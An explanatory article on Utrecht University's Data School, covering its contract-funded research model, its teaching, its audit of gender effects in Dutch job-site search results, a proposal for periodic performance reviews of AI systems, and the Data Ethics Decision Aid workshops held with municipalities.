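# Utrecht Data School and Mirko Tobias Schäfer's applied data ethics work

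## How the Data School began, how it is funded and how it works

The Data School is a teaching and research group at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. Its members study how data and algorithms change government, the media and public debate, much of it for paying clients such as ministries, municipalities, broadcasters and charities. For its first ten years it was called Utrecht Data School. It dropped "Utrecht" from its name on 1 May 2023 because university rules no longer allow unit names to include the city's name, which already appears in the logo beside them, according to the Centre for Digital Humanities' *New name for Utrecht Data School* (2023).

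The school's main subject is datafication, the recording of everyday activities and social interaction as data that organisations can analyse. Card payments, train journeys and clicks on a news site become rows in a table, which a city or company may use to plan services or predict events. The researchers want to know how this affects citizenship and democracy. Much of it happens out of public view, inside the organisations that collect the data, so gaining access to them is a large part of the difficulty.

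Mirko Tobias Schäfer, one of the two founders, came to the subject from media studies. He studied in Vienna, took his doctorate at Utrecht in 2008 and wrote *Bastard Culture!* (2011), a book on how users take part in cultural production online, which disputed the optimism of earlier writing on the subject. In 2013 he and Thomas Boeschoten, then a master's student at Utrecht, started the school. Boeschoten was unhappy that his programme offered so little data analysis, and the university had no money for a course on digital methods, which takes many teaching hours. Schäfer, for his part, kept failing to win research grants. He had not won a Veni, a Dutch grant for researchers early in their careers, and that often means "a subscription to NWO rejections", he told ten Berge, in *Engaged research and teaching respond to urgency and needs*. (NWO is the national research funder.)

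So the founders asked public bodies, companies and NGOs to pay for the course by commissioning small research projects from its students. Schäfer and van Schie (2019), in *Utrecht Data School*, describe the first two years as rather informal. Schäfer used one of his seminar groups for the projects. Boeschoten taught and supervised, and the partners' money paid his wage as a student assistant, which the department had no budget for. Iris Muis, who trained in law and international relations, joined in 2015 and came to manage relations with outside partners. Karin van Es, a media scholar, coordinated Datafied Society, a linked platform that turns the school's projects into academic research, and edited the book *The Datafied Society* (2017) with Schäfer.

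### Entrepreneurial research

Schäfer calls the school's method entrepreneurial research. The founders initially worked with partners because they needed money. They noticed that the access was worth more to them than the fees only when students were working alongside the partners' staff.

Schäfer's *Inside Datafication* (2024) gives the fullest account of how the Data School works. The researchers choose a sector where they want to observe datafication, mostly public administration or the media. They identify something that organisations there need and build a service or product to provide it, such as a social media analysis, a training course or a workshop. When an organisation buys it, the researchers work there as experts alongside data analysts, project managers and policy staff. While doing the job, they also collect evidence about who uses which data, who introduced the practice and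 why, and what the staff are able to do with the data. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people gain from working somewhere or with a certain tool and could not easily explain to an interviewer. The researchers then use what they learned in academic work and to improve their services, which helps them get into more organisations.

Schäfer described the commercial side to ten Berge as "land and expand". The first project is small and often has little to do with the school's research agenda, but it earns trust and lets the researchers see what other questions the organisation has. One product, the Digitale Raadgever (Digital Advisor), came about this way. In conversations with local councillors, researchers noticed that the councillors did not see data and AI as political issues, least of all local ones, so the researchers wrote a short guide with critical questions for councillors to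 ask. The municipality it was meant for had doubts, so they tested it in others and went back with the results. NWO turned down the application for the larger project behind the guide, the Dataworkplace, but the municipalities and provinces that had signed up as partners thought it relevant enough to pay for it themselves.

Schäfer takes care to distinguish this from academic entrepreneurship, in which a researcher starts with a finding and sells it through a spin-off company, a patent or a licence, whereas he starts with something to sell and uses the sale to do research. The distinction is a little less clear in practice, because the school licenses its Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA), a workshop for finding ethical issues in data projects, through the university's commercial holding company. Schäfer and van Schie would answer that the licence holders also help the school collect data on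 the tool's effects, and that the school has no interest in routine consulting.

Schäfer's precedent is a study of Marienthal, an Austrian textile village whose main employer, a factory, had closed. In 1931 the social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel began studying how mass unemployment affected the people there. One member of the team lived in the village for several weeks. The team organised a clothing drive, held health consultations and taught sewing, partly to ease the hardship and partly to see up close how people lived. Residents who trusted them kept diaries and recorded their spending. Schäfer sees the school's services in a similar way, as useful to the hosts and as a way for the researchers to observe.

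The comparison describes the Data School's technique well, but it fits the financial arrangement less well. The families in Marienthal received help as charity, while a municipality that hires the Data School is at once its client, its host and its object of study.

A later episode in Lazarsfeld's career comes closer to that situation, and Schäfer's interviewers raised it with him in 2018. By the 1940s Lazarsfeld was at Columbia University in New York, doing what he called administrative research, meaning research for a public or private agency. He acknowledged in a 1941 article that such work draws complaints from clients, who had hoped to get more for their money, and from other scholars, who find the questions too narrow because they leave out the politics and the society in which people make and use media. His opponents in this dispute were Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, of the Frankfurt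 School of critical social theory. The main issue is whether researchers who take their question from a client can still challenge what the client is doing.

In *Interview on Entrepreneurial Research*, Schäfer told Masson and van Es that administrative and critical research can follow one another. The school first describes, much as Lazarsfeld did, which data practices an organisation has and who introduced them. It then uses these descriptions in a wider critical study of how government by algorithm changes citizenship. He also thinks that scholars who keep their distance mostly end up lecturing to their own students. But when the interviewers suggested that Lazarsfeld had arguably failed to combine the two kinds of research, Schäfer conceded that moving between them is difficult. He partly blamed universities, which ask for social impact but don't take that work into account when they organise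 staff and money.

### Teaching

The course that started the Data School became an official practicum, Utrecht's term for an elective in practical skills. In 2019, according to Schäfer and van Schie, it ran for half a year in two parts and drew students from media studies, anthropology, psychology, computer science and other fields, as well as some working professionals. Some arrived not knowing how to use Excel, and more experienced participants helped the lecturer teach them.

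In the first three months the students learned to collect and clean data, analyse networks and present results visually. They used R for statistics, Gephi for networks and Tableau for charts, and had an introduction to the programming language Python. In the next three months each team did a project for one of the partners, usually in the partner's offices. The teams met every week to compare progress and problems. At the end they presented their results at a symposium attended by the partners and handed in a report on their findings and method.

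The school also changed how internships work. In an ordinary internship, the lecturer can hardly judge what a student learns at the company. The school's "embedded research assistants", master's students in new media, spent four days a week with an outside organisation and the fifth at the school, where staff supervised the project and trained them in whatever it required. The organisation paid a market rate for both the intern and the supervision.

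A separate course for municipal staff and local councillors consisted of ten four-hour classes on the political implications of data practices and on techniques of analysis. Schäfer told ten Berge that teaching people in mid-career is practical because an experienced official can use the school's ideas at once, while a new graduate can seldom change much in an organisation. The school still runs courses for professionals, some open to individuals and others in-house, including training in the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a set of questions for government teams deciding on an algorithm. Schäfer said the in-house courses sell better because they come through the school's own contacts and go with tools that the organisations already want to use.

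### Choosing partners

Each practicum had room for three partners, and the school met with an organisation at least three times before taking it on. At the first meeting, the organisation explained what data it had, what it did with them and what it was planning. The school's staff then explained that students had to learn something from the project, that it had to fit the school's research on datafication, and that the university's contracts promised best effort, not a polished product. They also asked for access to data and time from the organisation's employees. If both sides wanted to continue, they drew up research questions and a rough plan at a second meeting, and the school sent a cost estimate, which was low compared with a commercial firm's price. At the third meeting, about two months before the start, they wrote the problem statement for the students and settled the legal and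 practical details, including which devices the students would use. In a project on burglaries in the city of Gouda, for example, students could handle the sensitive data only on computers in the council's building.

Schäfer and van Schie name three criteria for the choice: research interest, the students' chances to learn, and ethics. They also preferred to work in public administration, public media and public space. The Walraven Group, which makes fasteners for the building trade, belonged to none of these fields, and the school at first turned it away but later accepted it. Walraven offered the students its complete database, which covered more than 10,000 items with their prices, sales, margins and storage costs. The chief information officer, a process manager and the sales director for Germany also gave the students a good deal of their time. The project had little to do with democracy,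 so it shows that good teaching conditions could outweigh the research agenda.

By 2024 the procedure had expanded to include a short phone call before the first meeting and an evaluation after the project, where the two sides also discuss possible further work.

### Money and independence

When Schäfer and van Schie told colleagues about the model, they usually assumed that its greatest difficulty was dependence on the partners. A group that relies on fees from the organisations it studies might take up only questions that somebody will pay for, or soften a finding to win the next contract. A partner might also try to block publication.

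Schäfer, van Es and Muis (2023) reply in *Investigating the Datafied Society* that every project has to fit the school's research themes and allow academic publication. They add that the university pays for research time and some basic running costs, which makes the school "financially independent" of its partners and able to decline projects. The school also keeps projects small so that it never relies on one client, and any member of the management team can veto a partner without giving a reason.

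The school has turned clients away. A manager at a large European bank wanted it to match the bank's defaulting debtors with their social media contacts, on the theory that defaulters' friends are bad risks too. A data warehouse asked for indicators of money laundering, but the school had no legal grounds to inspect the transactions. It broke off contact with the US Department of Homeland Security, which wanted comments on an ethical framework, and it refused a project for Google because the conditions would have limited its academic freedom. All of these refusals came before there was a contract. They are good evidence that the school can refuse a project at the outset, but little evidence of what happens when a partner dislikes a result halfway through.

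Schäfer writes that the school and its host organisation sometimes agree to delay publishing a text or to leave sensitive information out of it. His 2019 *Field Notes* explains that the school's researchers do not arrive at an organisation and start issuing warnings, because a morally superior manner would end the conversation and any chance to intervene. He calls this "suspended judgement", a phrase he borrows from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. The approach is reasonable for fieldwork, but it means that the researchers' wish to keep access affects what they say to their hosts and when.

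The reply's claim of financial independence is harder to accept as it stands, because a year later Schäfer wrote in his 2024 chapter that partners outside the university had funded the school "almost exclusively" for its whole existence. Both statements can be true only if they concern different things. The university provides offices, administration and legal help and pays the academic staff, while the outside money pays for extra teaching hours, additional researchers and longer contracts. On that reading, the school could lose any one client and stay its current size, but not most of them.

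In 2018 Schäfer told Masson and van Es that the school at times had to let promising research go and move on to the next paid project, to earn the money that kept it and Datafied Society running. His remark suggests that the base funding does not free the school from financial pressure. He describes a shortage of time rather than clients wanting a certain answer, and this leaves less room for the slower work of turning a finished project into research, which is supposed to set the school apart from a consultancy. He also told ten Berge that he no longer sets his research agenda alone and is partly led by urgent questions in society, a change he welcomes. Schäfer and colleagues concede that a school living on contract research alone would lean towards whatever issues emerge in the field today. Their remedy is continued public money for basic research, which fees cannot replace.

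Fees also influence which organisations the school can study. Small municipalities often have neither the time nor the money for research, and Schäfer said it is quite difficult to get assignments from them. Evidence from paid projects will therefore tend to come from larger or richer public bodies.

Nearly everything on record about the school's independence comes from the people who run it. One of them, van Es, was both a colleague of Schäfer's and one of his interviewers in 2018. Still, they are fairly candid, and they supplied most of the material for the case against them.

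### Staff and planning

The founders see short projects and staff turnover as bigger problems than dependence on clients. In 2019 most projects lasted three to six months, and the school had won its first two-year project only in 2018. This made long-term planning nearly impossible, so the managers worked with "what-if" scenarios and kept a plan B ready. Employees looked for another job after about two years because the school could not afford full-time posts, the university avoided permanent contracts, and people who can analyse data and know how government works get attractive offers elsewhere.

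University administration was designed for grants, where a funder transfers a sum and the researcher spends it according to a fixed budget. The school earns and spends as it goes, and sometimes has to invest first. It paid an employee for almost a year to develop the prototype of DEDA, and it took two years to know that the investment had succeeded. The university's accounting software, which covers the next four years, always showed a deficit for the school, even though the school earned its money before spending it.

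Schäfer says that an entrepreneurial researcher has two jobs, and that universities mostly reward only the academic one. Finding a partner can take many meetings over coffee and several free lectures, which are not part of an academic job description. In the early years, he and the school's lecturer published less than they wanted to. Project income later paid for more research time, but he still warns that scholars on temporary contracts cannot risk their careers on this kind of work.

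### Place in the university

In 2019 the school was formally only a project within the Department of Media and Culture Studies, but that year it became more closely tied to the university's research strategy. Utrecht chose four new focus areas, programmes that bring several disciplines together on one social problem, and gave them 1.6 million euros to share from September 2019 to August 2023. One was Governing the Digital Society, which studies how democracies can govern platforms, data and algorithms well. Schäfer initially led it with the media scholar José van Dijck, the governance scholar Albert Meijer and the law professor Anna Gerbrandy. Data School's *Governing the Digital Society is a new focus area at Utrecht University* presented the school as the place where the programme could test policy options and train students.

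Utrecht University still listed the focus area as current in 2026, after its first grant had ended. The university's *Organisation* page that year named van Dijck and Anne Helmond as directors, with Schäfer in the core team and van Es among the leaders of the area's special interest groups.

The school moved into the Centre for Digital Humanities on 1 March 2022. The Centre supports digital research by humanities faculty staff and students. Data School's *New horizons* (2022) announced the move and a new division of roles. Schäfer, who had just taken a post in computer science, would lead the school on behalf of the science faculty, van Es would lead it on behalf of the humanities faculty, and Muis would run operations. The Centre still listed all three in those roles in September 2026. The Data School's team page, as of July 2026, also named Machtelt Oudenhuijzen as interim team lead.

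The school's funding has become more varied since its rejected grant bids. In January 2025, the school invited humanities scholars to apply for vouchers of 8,000 euros each for research with outside partners, under a university plan to increase the impact of research. That July, the Centre for Digital Humanities' *Data School* news page reported a grant of 125,000 euros from the SIDN Fund and Topsector ICT. The school won it together with the centre's software engineers for a project on checking how well AI systems perform.

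## Analysing data and testing algorithms for outside partners

In some of the Data School's projects, students or staff analyse a partner's data or work on a partner's question about an algorithm. One of these was the practicum project on burglaries in Gouda, which Schäfer and van Schie describe in some detail.

### Burglaries in Gouda

In 2018 Gouda had the highest risk of home burglary of any Dutch municipality, although recent figures showed a decline. The local authorities had already analysed data on offenders, victims and the addresses involved, but had never looked at the surroundings of the houses. The municipality wanted to try this as a data science experiment. Four students collected data on weather and time, neighbourhood quality, social cohesion, and how safe residents felt.

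The students chose the databases together with the police and the city administration. Some of the records contained postcodes and house numbers, which can identify a single household, so the data protection officers of both organisations helped design the research. Sensitive data also had to stay on the council's own computers.

The team then compared past burglaries with factors such as trees, street lamps, dog ownership, neighbourhood WhatsApp groups and the position of kitchens. Burglaries were more common where there were more trees, where neighbours had a WhatsApp group to watch the area, and where kitchens faced the street.

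The police cannot tell from these correlations what causes burglaries. The students could not establish a causal link for the WhatsApp groups, and the burglaries may well have come first, since neighbours have a good reason to start a group after a break-in. Trees might give a burglar cover, but streets with many trees may also have older or more expensive houses. The team did have a plausible explanation for the kitchens. In the evening, residents of such houses sit in a living room on the garden side and do not notice what happens in the street. Testing this would require comparing otherwise similar houses with different layouts. Also, the more factors a team compares with one city's burglary record, the more likely it is that a few will match by chance.

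Collecting and preparing the data was a major part of the work, and it revealed that Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, divided Gouda into districts differently from the city itself. Combining the two sources can therefore place a burglary in the wrong district and match it with the wrong neighbourhood figures. The mismatch misrepresented the burglaries in two cases, and the statistics office promised to adopt the city's division, which may be the project's firmest result.

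Afterwards the city and the local police agreed to keep using the students' analysis for two years, to learn more about how break-ins relate to their surroundings. Schäfer and van Schie list the agreement among the school's effects on society. The school had also extended the practice it studies, by giving authorities who already analysed offenders, victims and addresses a method for analysing trees, kitchens and neighbours' group chats. This put it in a very good position to study how new data enter police work, but Schäfer and van Schie write about the correlations and the agreement and leave out what officers did with the results and whether burglaries fell.

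### Tool criticism

The trouble with the district boundaries is a small example of what members of the group were writing about that same year under the name tool criticism. *Tool criticism* (Van Es, Wieringa and Schäfer, 2018) defines it as a critical inquiry into the technologies that researchers use to produce knowledge. The inquiry covers how a tool works, its intended use, its interface and its built-in assumptions, and how these affect the research and its results. Van Es, Wieringa and Schäfer wanted one name for work that was already going on separately in several disciplines.

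They worry that humanities scholars borrow software from accounting, marketing or the natural sciences, much of which is easy to use without understanding it. In *Tool Criticism and the Computational Turn*, a longer article from 2021, van Es, Schäfer and Wieringa give the example of Excel, which turns some gene names into dates, so that SEP2 becomes 2 September. Researchers in Melbourne estimated that this error affected about a fifth of genomics publications that included gene lists.

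Gephi, the network program that the practicum's students learned, can sort the points of a network into clusters. It starts from a point that it picks at random, so a second run on the same data may put some points in a different cluster. Schäfer once used a program called Issue Crawler to map the links between shops selling modchips, which are chips for modifying game consoles. The map showed Twitter at the centre of the trade, but many of the shops' websites just had a button linking to their Twitter account. In another study, on the online debate about land grabbing, an anonymous reviewer noticed that an important organisation was missing. Issue Crawler can find only organisations that have a website, and this one had none.

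The same mistake can be expensive outside a university. In *Towards a Reflexive Digital Data Analysis*, Van Es, López Coombs and Boeschoten recall the Icelandic volcanic eruption of April 2010, when authorities grounded flights across Europe based on computer simulations of the ash cloud that nobody had supplemented with samples of the ash in the air.

The program Gephi had no undo button and kept no record of a researcher's steps, so colleagues could not check how a network diagram was made. The group responded with a plugin that automatically logs selected choices and settings alongside the diagram. This makes a result easier to check, although a reader still has to know which settings matter.

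### Job titles on employment websites

In December 2020 the school tested the search functions of employment websites for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which had commissioned the study after receiving reports of possible discrimination by the websites' algorithms. Everts, Muis and colleagues (2021) report the results in *'Wie zoekt, zal vinden'* ("Seek and you shall find"). Because the institute was the client, the researchers did not have to judge the organisation that paid them. But the websites' owners had not invited the study, and the researchers had no technical documentation. They therefore used reverse engineering, entering controlled input and inferring from the output what the algorithm did.

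The researchers chose four job sites, which they call A, B, C and D. Three were among the five largest in the Netherlands, and the fourth was for highly educated job seekers. The first phase examined whether people with different profiles see different vacancies. None of the sites had a field for sex, ethnicity or age, so the researchers signalled these through names, years of work experience and the age on a linked Gmail account. They made twelve fake job seekers, two for each of six combinations, so that they could attribute any difference between matching profiles to chance. All twelve had studied psychology and worked as psychologists.

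With each profile, the researchers searched every site for the same ten terms, including the Dutch words for carpenter, programmer and secretary. They did all 480 searches by hand because three of the sites prohibited automated collection, and they saved the top three results each time. To rule out other influences, they deleted cookies before every search, kept the same IP address and varied the order of profiles and searches.

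The researchers found no sign of discrimination by profile. On site A, the first result was always the same. Only 6% of the results in second and third place were unique to one search, and these showed no relation to sex, background or age. Site B gave everyone identical results apart from some advertised vacancies, and sites C and D showed no notable differences apart from a few advertisements. The researchers could not trace the differences in advertisements to the profiles either.

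This is reassuring only for a narrow case. The profiles used to test for age discrimination were all women with Dutch names, so the study could not detect age discrimination against men or people with foreign names. Deleting the cookies kept the comparison clean but also removed the browsing history that a site might use to personalise results for a real visitor. A site that ignores names would also treat Henk and Youssef alike even if it used other data to treat visitors differently.

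In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) did find a difference when they compared male and female profiles on job platforms. Jobs recommended only to the woman in a pair advertised somewhat lower wages, and their wording contained 0.58 standard deviations more stereotypically female content than those recommended only to the man. Zhang and Kuhn traced the gaps mainly to matching algorithms that use a worker's declared gender as direct input, while recruiters' reactions to CVs contributed little. Recommendations differ from search results, but the finding suggests one reason why the Dutch sites, which did not ask for gender, showed no bias.

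In the second phase, the researchers searched for fifteen gendered Dutch job titles and their neutral counterparts without logging in. For example, a *leraar* is a male teacher or a teacher in general, a *lerares* is a female teacher, and *docent* is neutral. They left out site D, which belonged to the same parent company as C and behaved much like it. They examined the first ten results for the words for teacher, secretary and hostess, and the first three for the others.

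The vacancies a visitor sees depend on how the search function matches words. It gives every vacancy a relevance score and shows those above a threshold. The simplest kind of search function looks for the literal search term. Another reduces words to a common stem, so that a search for *kokkin*, a female cook, also finds vacancies for a *kok*. A third uses word embeddings, which represent words as long lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings, so it can connect "teacher" with "job in education".

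On sites A and B, 80 to 100% of the results examined for *leraar* and *lerares* were neutrally worded vacancies. Site C returned neutral vacancies fairly often for *leraar* but never for *lerares*, so anyone who searched for the female word missed the vacancies for a *docent*. For *secretaresse*, a word for secretary that most people still associate with women, 50% of the results were neutral on B, 40% on A and 10% on C. Searches for a neutral title returned no gendered titles on any site.

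Everts and colleagues conclude that search functions can counteract, reproduce or amplify gender stereotypes, and that the three sites showed all of these effects. The only evidence for amplification is one vacancy, a teaching assistant job that site A included in its ten results for *lerares* but not in its results for *leraar*. The researchers warn against generalising from this vacancy, but they still include it in their overall conclusion, where the evidence looks stronger than it is. Several other job titles were too rare to say much about. For example, the sites had between two and eight vacancies for a *stewardess*.

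Tool criticism is also useful for examining the researchers' own measures. They also counted all vacancies for each term, assuming that similar totals for a gendered and a neutral word meant that the site treated them as one category. This worked for teachers. For cleaners, the totals differed widely even on B, which suggested that the site was not neutralising the female word *schoonmaakster*. Closer inspection showed that A and B did convert it, but to *schoonmaker*, originally the male form, while the researchers had listed *schoonmaakmedewerker* as the neutral word. Their list also had *acteur* as the neutral counterpart of *actrice*. The percentages therefore depended on which words the researchers had classed as neutral.

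Van Es and colleagues borrow a question from the sociologist Noortje Marres that fits site C well: "Are we researching society or technology?" Everts and colleagues think that C most likely uses a simple literal search. If it searched only the titles, though, a search for *leraar* could not have returned vacancies for a *docent*. Perhaps it also searches the text of the advertisement, and employers looking for a *docent* often write *leraar* further down but seldom *lerares*. The unequal results would then come from the employers' wording, which the search function merely reproduces. The effect on the person searching is the same either way, but the site's operators need to know which explanation is right to fix the problem.

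Van Es, Everts and Muis also published the study in the journal *First Monday*, under a title that describes the danger as allocative harm. In research on fairness, this means that a system withholds an opportunity or a resource, such as a job or a loan, from some people. A search function may do this kind of harm even if no employer rejects anyone, because job seekers cannot apply for vacancies they never see. The tests showed that vacancies were missing from search results. They did not include real job seekers, who might try a second search term, so they do not show how many people lost a chance of a job.

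The report advises websites to examine their algorithms and to prefer more complex search functions to literal ones. According to Schäfer and colleagues, the study "immediately led to changes", but they do not say what changed or on which site. Without a second round of searches, the effect is hard to judge. The institute has since commissioned *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), which discusses the value and limits of quantitative methods for measuring and preventing discrimination by algorithms.

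### Performance reviews for AI systems

A test from outside also goes out of date, because a company can change its algorithm the next day. The searches of December 2020 cover only four websites in one month. A later project took up this problem with two Dutch supervisory authorities, the Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority and the Authority for Digital Infrastructure. *AI auditing through performance appraisals* (2025), an article in *AI & Society*, draws on that work. It argues that supervisors urgently need regular documentation of how AI systems function, and that organisations already have a suitable model in the way they assess employees and keep personnel files.

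Iris Muis, who led the project, compared the usual tests before an organisation adopts an AI system to a job interview. Once the system was in use, her team found, nobody monitored or evaluated it in a structured way. Their answer is a periodic performance review, which Utrecht University describes as a questionnaire in four parts:

- **Tasks:** what the system does, and whether its tasks or its code have changed.
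- **Performance:** whether it has made mistakes and whether it meets expectations.
- **Organisation:** who is responsible for it, whether those responsibilities are clear, and what happened to concerns from an earlier review.
- **Development:** how the organisation could improve the system, and whether a better technology has become available.

Data School's *Performance review for AI* gives another reason to repeat the exercise even when the code stays the same. Laws, social norms and the organisation itself change, so a purpose that was acceptable when the system was introduced may not be a few years later.

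The comparison with employees is practical because personnel departments already know how to schedule reviews, keep files and follow up on complaints. But it is imperfect, because an AI system cannot explain a mistake or take responsibility for it as an employee can, so the people around it have to do both. The part on organisation is therefore probably the most important of the four, and an outside test cannot replace it. The searches on site C showed which vacancies were missing, but not whether the company knew about the problem, who had chosen the search method or whether anyone had the authority to change it.

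The article presents the review as a proposal and invites other researchers to examine whether such instruments are viable and whether existing personnel procedures can support them. The review's usefulness will depend largely on the people who fill in the form. An organisation that keeps no record of its system's errors can truthfully answer that it knows of none, so a supervisor would need to test the system to find out whether it makes any.

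## The Data Ethics Decision Aid and what its workshops showed

The Data School's Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA) is used while a team can still change or abandon a data or AI project, whereas a performance review is possible only once the organisation is using the system. DEDA consists of a poster of questions, a handbook and a workshop in which the people working on a project discuss its ethical issues.

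### From moral theories to the team's own values

The City of Utrecht commissioned DEDA, and Aline Franzke developed it with fellow students of applied ethics under Schäfer's supervision. Franzke, Muis and Schäfer (2021) write in *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)* that the work grew out of eight interviews in December 2015 and January 2016 with data analysts, a privacy officer, a security officer and others who worked in or for the municipality. During 2016 the team built prototypes and tried them out on the same officials.

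The first prototype was little more than a list of values and rules, which gave officials hardly any guidance on a particular project. The next had separate modules on subjects such as bias and consent, and suggested ways to change a project or drop it. After more feedback, the team turned it into a poster to lay on a table, so that people would work on it together. Officials elsewhere also needed something practical. Field notes from April 2021 in *Paper vs. practice*, a study of data professionals in the Dutch public sector, record a speaker who knew that algorithms should be explainable and accountable but asked, "yes but how?"

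Version 1.0, published in March 2017 as *Data Ethics Decision Aid*, has 29 numbered questions and ends with a section on moral theories, which the team was supposed to apply to its project. A utilitarian, for example, would look for the outcome that is best for the most people, while a Kantian would check whether the project respects the autonomy of everyone involved. Ten researchers who tried the tool in November 2016 had no trouble with this step, but civil servants found it confusing because few of them had studied philosophy. In the 2020 poster, the school therefore replaced it with a comparison between the project and the values of the participants and their organisation. The theories remained for a while as a chapter in the 2022 handbook.

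The change made DEDA easier to use, but comparing a project with an organisation's values mainly shows whether the project is consistent with them. A moral theory can give people a reason to criticise those values. Franzke and colleagues defend starting from people's existing values, arguing that municipalities have different priorities and that general principles are hard to apply to a specific case. They concede that teams may then reach different decisions on similar cases.

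Later versions mostly added subjects. The 2022 poster has new questions on false positives and false negatives, on how far a person may deviate from an algorithm, and on when the team will evaluate the project. Version 4.0 consists of a poster from October 2025 and a handbook from February 2026. Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid Handbook* (2026) discusses the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, and warns that algorithms outside the law's definition of AI can have just as much impact. It also covers:

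- **AI literacy:** whether employees understand how a system works, its risks and their own responsibilities.
- **Deskilling:** the loss of skills when technology takes over specialised work.
- **Data sovereignty:** whether the organisation keeps control of its data and avoids depending on one supplier.
- **Climate:** the energy and hardware a project needs, and any savings it makes possible.

### A session from start to finish

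Four to eight people sit around each poster for three to four hours. According to the school's page *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)*, its in-house workshop takes up to 25 people, who can work in several groups. Participants should come from different disciplines and bring a real project. The questions run in a spiral, so nobody can read them all from one seat and participants have to read them aloud to each other. Franzke and colleagues hope this gets everyone talking and weakens the hierarchy between bosses and employees.

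Before the discussion, each participant writes down one or two personal values and one or two of the organisation's values, each on its own sticky note. The group then answers six introductory questions about the reason for the project, its content and goal, the measures that will follow from the results, the people affected and possible problems. One person takes notes. If the group lacks the information to answer a question, finding it becomes an action point.

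The technical questions come next and cover the source and quality of the data, the choice of algorithm and its errors, anonymisation, the presentation of results, and access to the data. Participants may skip any that are irrelevant to the current phase. The societal questions follow, covering privacy, bias, the organisation's own staff, communication with the public, and long-term effects. One of these is whether the team has carried out a Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA), which EU privacy law requires when processing personal data poses a high privacy risk. A DEDA session cannot replace a DPIA, but the answers can help with one.

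The participants then return to their sticky notes and, one by one, place their values beside the part of the poster where the project affects them most, explaining why. If somebody wrote "transparency" and none of the answers reflect it, the group discusses what it would have to change.

Finally, the group reviews its action points and decides under what conditions the project can or cannot go ahead. It also names the main ethical issues and any unexpected insights, and assesses how well the project protects the values on the notes. The completed poster can form the basis of a report, which a council member or journalist could later request.

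### Predicting which households will fall into debt

In October 2018 the school moderated a workshop in a small municipality where many residents had money problems. The municipality wanted an algorithm to identify people at high risk of financial trouble, so that it could offer them help before they went bankrupt. Schäfer, Muis, Lotje Siffels and David van den Berg describe the case in their chapter *Public Values and Technological Change* (2022). For three hours the participants kept returning to the resident's point of view, asking questions such as "When do we make the citizen feel happy and glad?" They knew that an unannounced visit from an official offering help can seem patronising and invasive.

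How often an official would visit the wrong household depends on the model. As an invented example, suppose the model covers 1,000 households, of which 50 will fall into debt. It flags 80 households, 40 of them correctly.

| | Will fall into debt | Will not fall into debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 4.0 handbook explains three measures for a model of this kind. Precision is the share of flagged households that will fall into debt, here 40 out of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of households heading for debt that the model flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all households that the model classifies correctly, here 950 out of 1,000 (40 flagged and 910 not flagged), or 95%.

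A supplier could truthfully call this model 95% accurate, although half of the visits would go to people who did not need them. A model that never flagged anyone would also be 95% accurate, because 950 of the households are not heading for debt. The team therefore has to look at the errors separately, which questions 19 and 20 cover in Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)* (2025), the current poster. If the municipality lowers the threshold for flagging a household, it will probably find some of the ten that the model missed, but it will also visit more people who do not need it.

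The harm from the 40 false alarms depends on what happens after the model flags a household. Questions 16 and 17 cover whether the output is decisive or advisory and how free an official is to deviate from it. An official who checks the list first could prevent some of the needless visits. But people tend to trust a computer's answer too readily (automation bias), so the official may need training, which question 18 covers.

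For question 33, the group would discuss whether a visit could stigmatise a family. Questions 38 and 39 concern the rights to object and to opt out, which are difficult to offer here because a household does not know it is on the list until someone visits. Question 34 concerns feedback loops. If the help works, a correctly flagged family never falls into debt, and next year's data will make the warning look like a mistake. Unless the municipality records which families it helped, a new model may learn not to flag similar ones.

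Deciding how many unnecessary visits are acceptable to keep one family out of debt is a political choice, which none of these questions settles. In several workshops, it was unclear who had the authority to make such choices.

### What the researchers observed

By the time of the 2022 chapter, the school had held DEDA workshops with more than sixty organisations. The chapter is based on field notes from eleven workshops. Researchers took part as moderators and experts while studying the group, a method called participatory observation. At least two attended each workshop. The researchers noted what participants said, how they justified their choices and how they treated each other, and compared notes afterwards. More than one person then coded all the notes, labelling passages by subject to find recurring themes.

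The researchers organised their findings with the strategic triangle from Mark Moore's book *Creating Public Value* (1995). Moore argues that public managers have to align the public value they want to create, their operational capacity (money, staff, skills and technology), and the authorising environment, meaning the politicians and others whose support makes a plan legitimate. DEDA's questions partly draw on the same triangle, so the notes predictably touch on all three parts. The cases in which one part undermined another are more informative.

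Data literacy, a form of operational capacity, varied widely. At one large municipality the discussion went smoothly because the group included both people with data skills and people who knew the policy field. At another, participants did not understand the difference between anonymising data, which is irreversible, and pseudonymising them, which someone with the key can undo. Expertise was sometimes available but unused. One data protection officer first heard about a project at the workshop and told the researchers afterwards that he would never approve it.

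Municipalities without enough expertise relied on consultants and software developers, who could then negotiate to own all or part of the data. In one workshop, nobody from the municipality could explain why the project needed the techniques its supplier had proposed, except to say that the supplier thought they were the best. This made an ethical discussion almost impossible, because the group could not judge whether the techniques were proportionate or explain them to the public.

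Lack of knowledge also led civil servants to exceed their mandate. In September 2018 a large government organisation brought a seemingly simple project to a workshop: modernising its website. The site could show everyone the same pages or tailor them to each visitor's needs. The participants soon realised that personalisation would end citizens' equal access to government information, and that someone would have to decide what each person saw. They concluded that this decision belonged to politicians. Without the discussion, they might well have made it themselves as a technical choice.

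In the chapter, Schäfer, Muis and their co-authors conclude that awareness of the ethical issues in data projects is often low, but they also call civil servants' ethical awareness generally very high. The website case suggests how both can be true. The civil servants cared about equality and argued about it competently once they saw that it was at stake, but they had not noticed that the design of a website could affect it. Similarly, the remarks quoted from the debt workshop are about how residents would experience the offer of help, and none is about the model's errors.

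On this reading, officials need lessons in how data and algorithms work more than reminders to care about citizens. The researchers also tentatively recommend better data literacy. They describe a strong correlation between data literacy and ethical awareness, but they base this on their field notes and measured neither.

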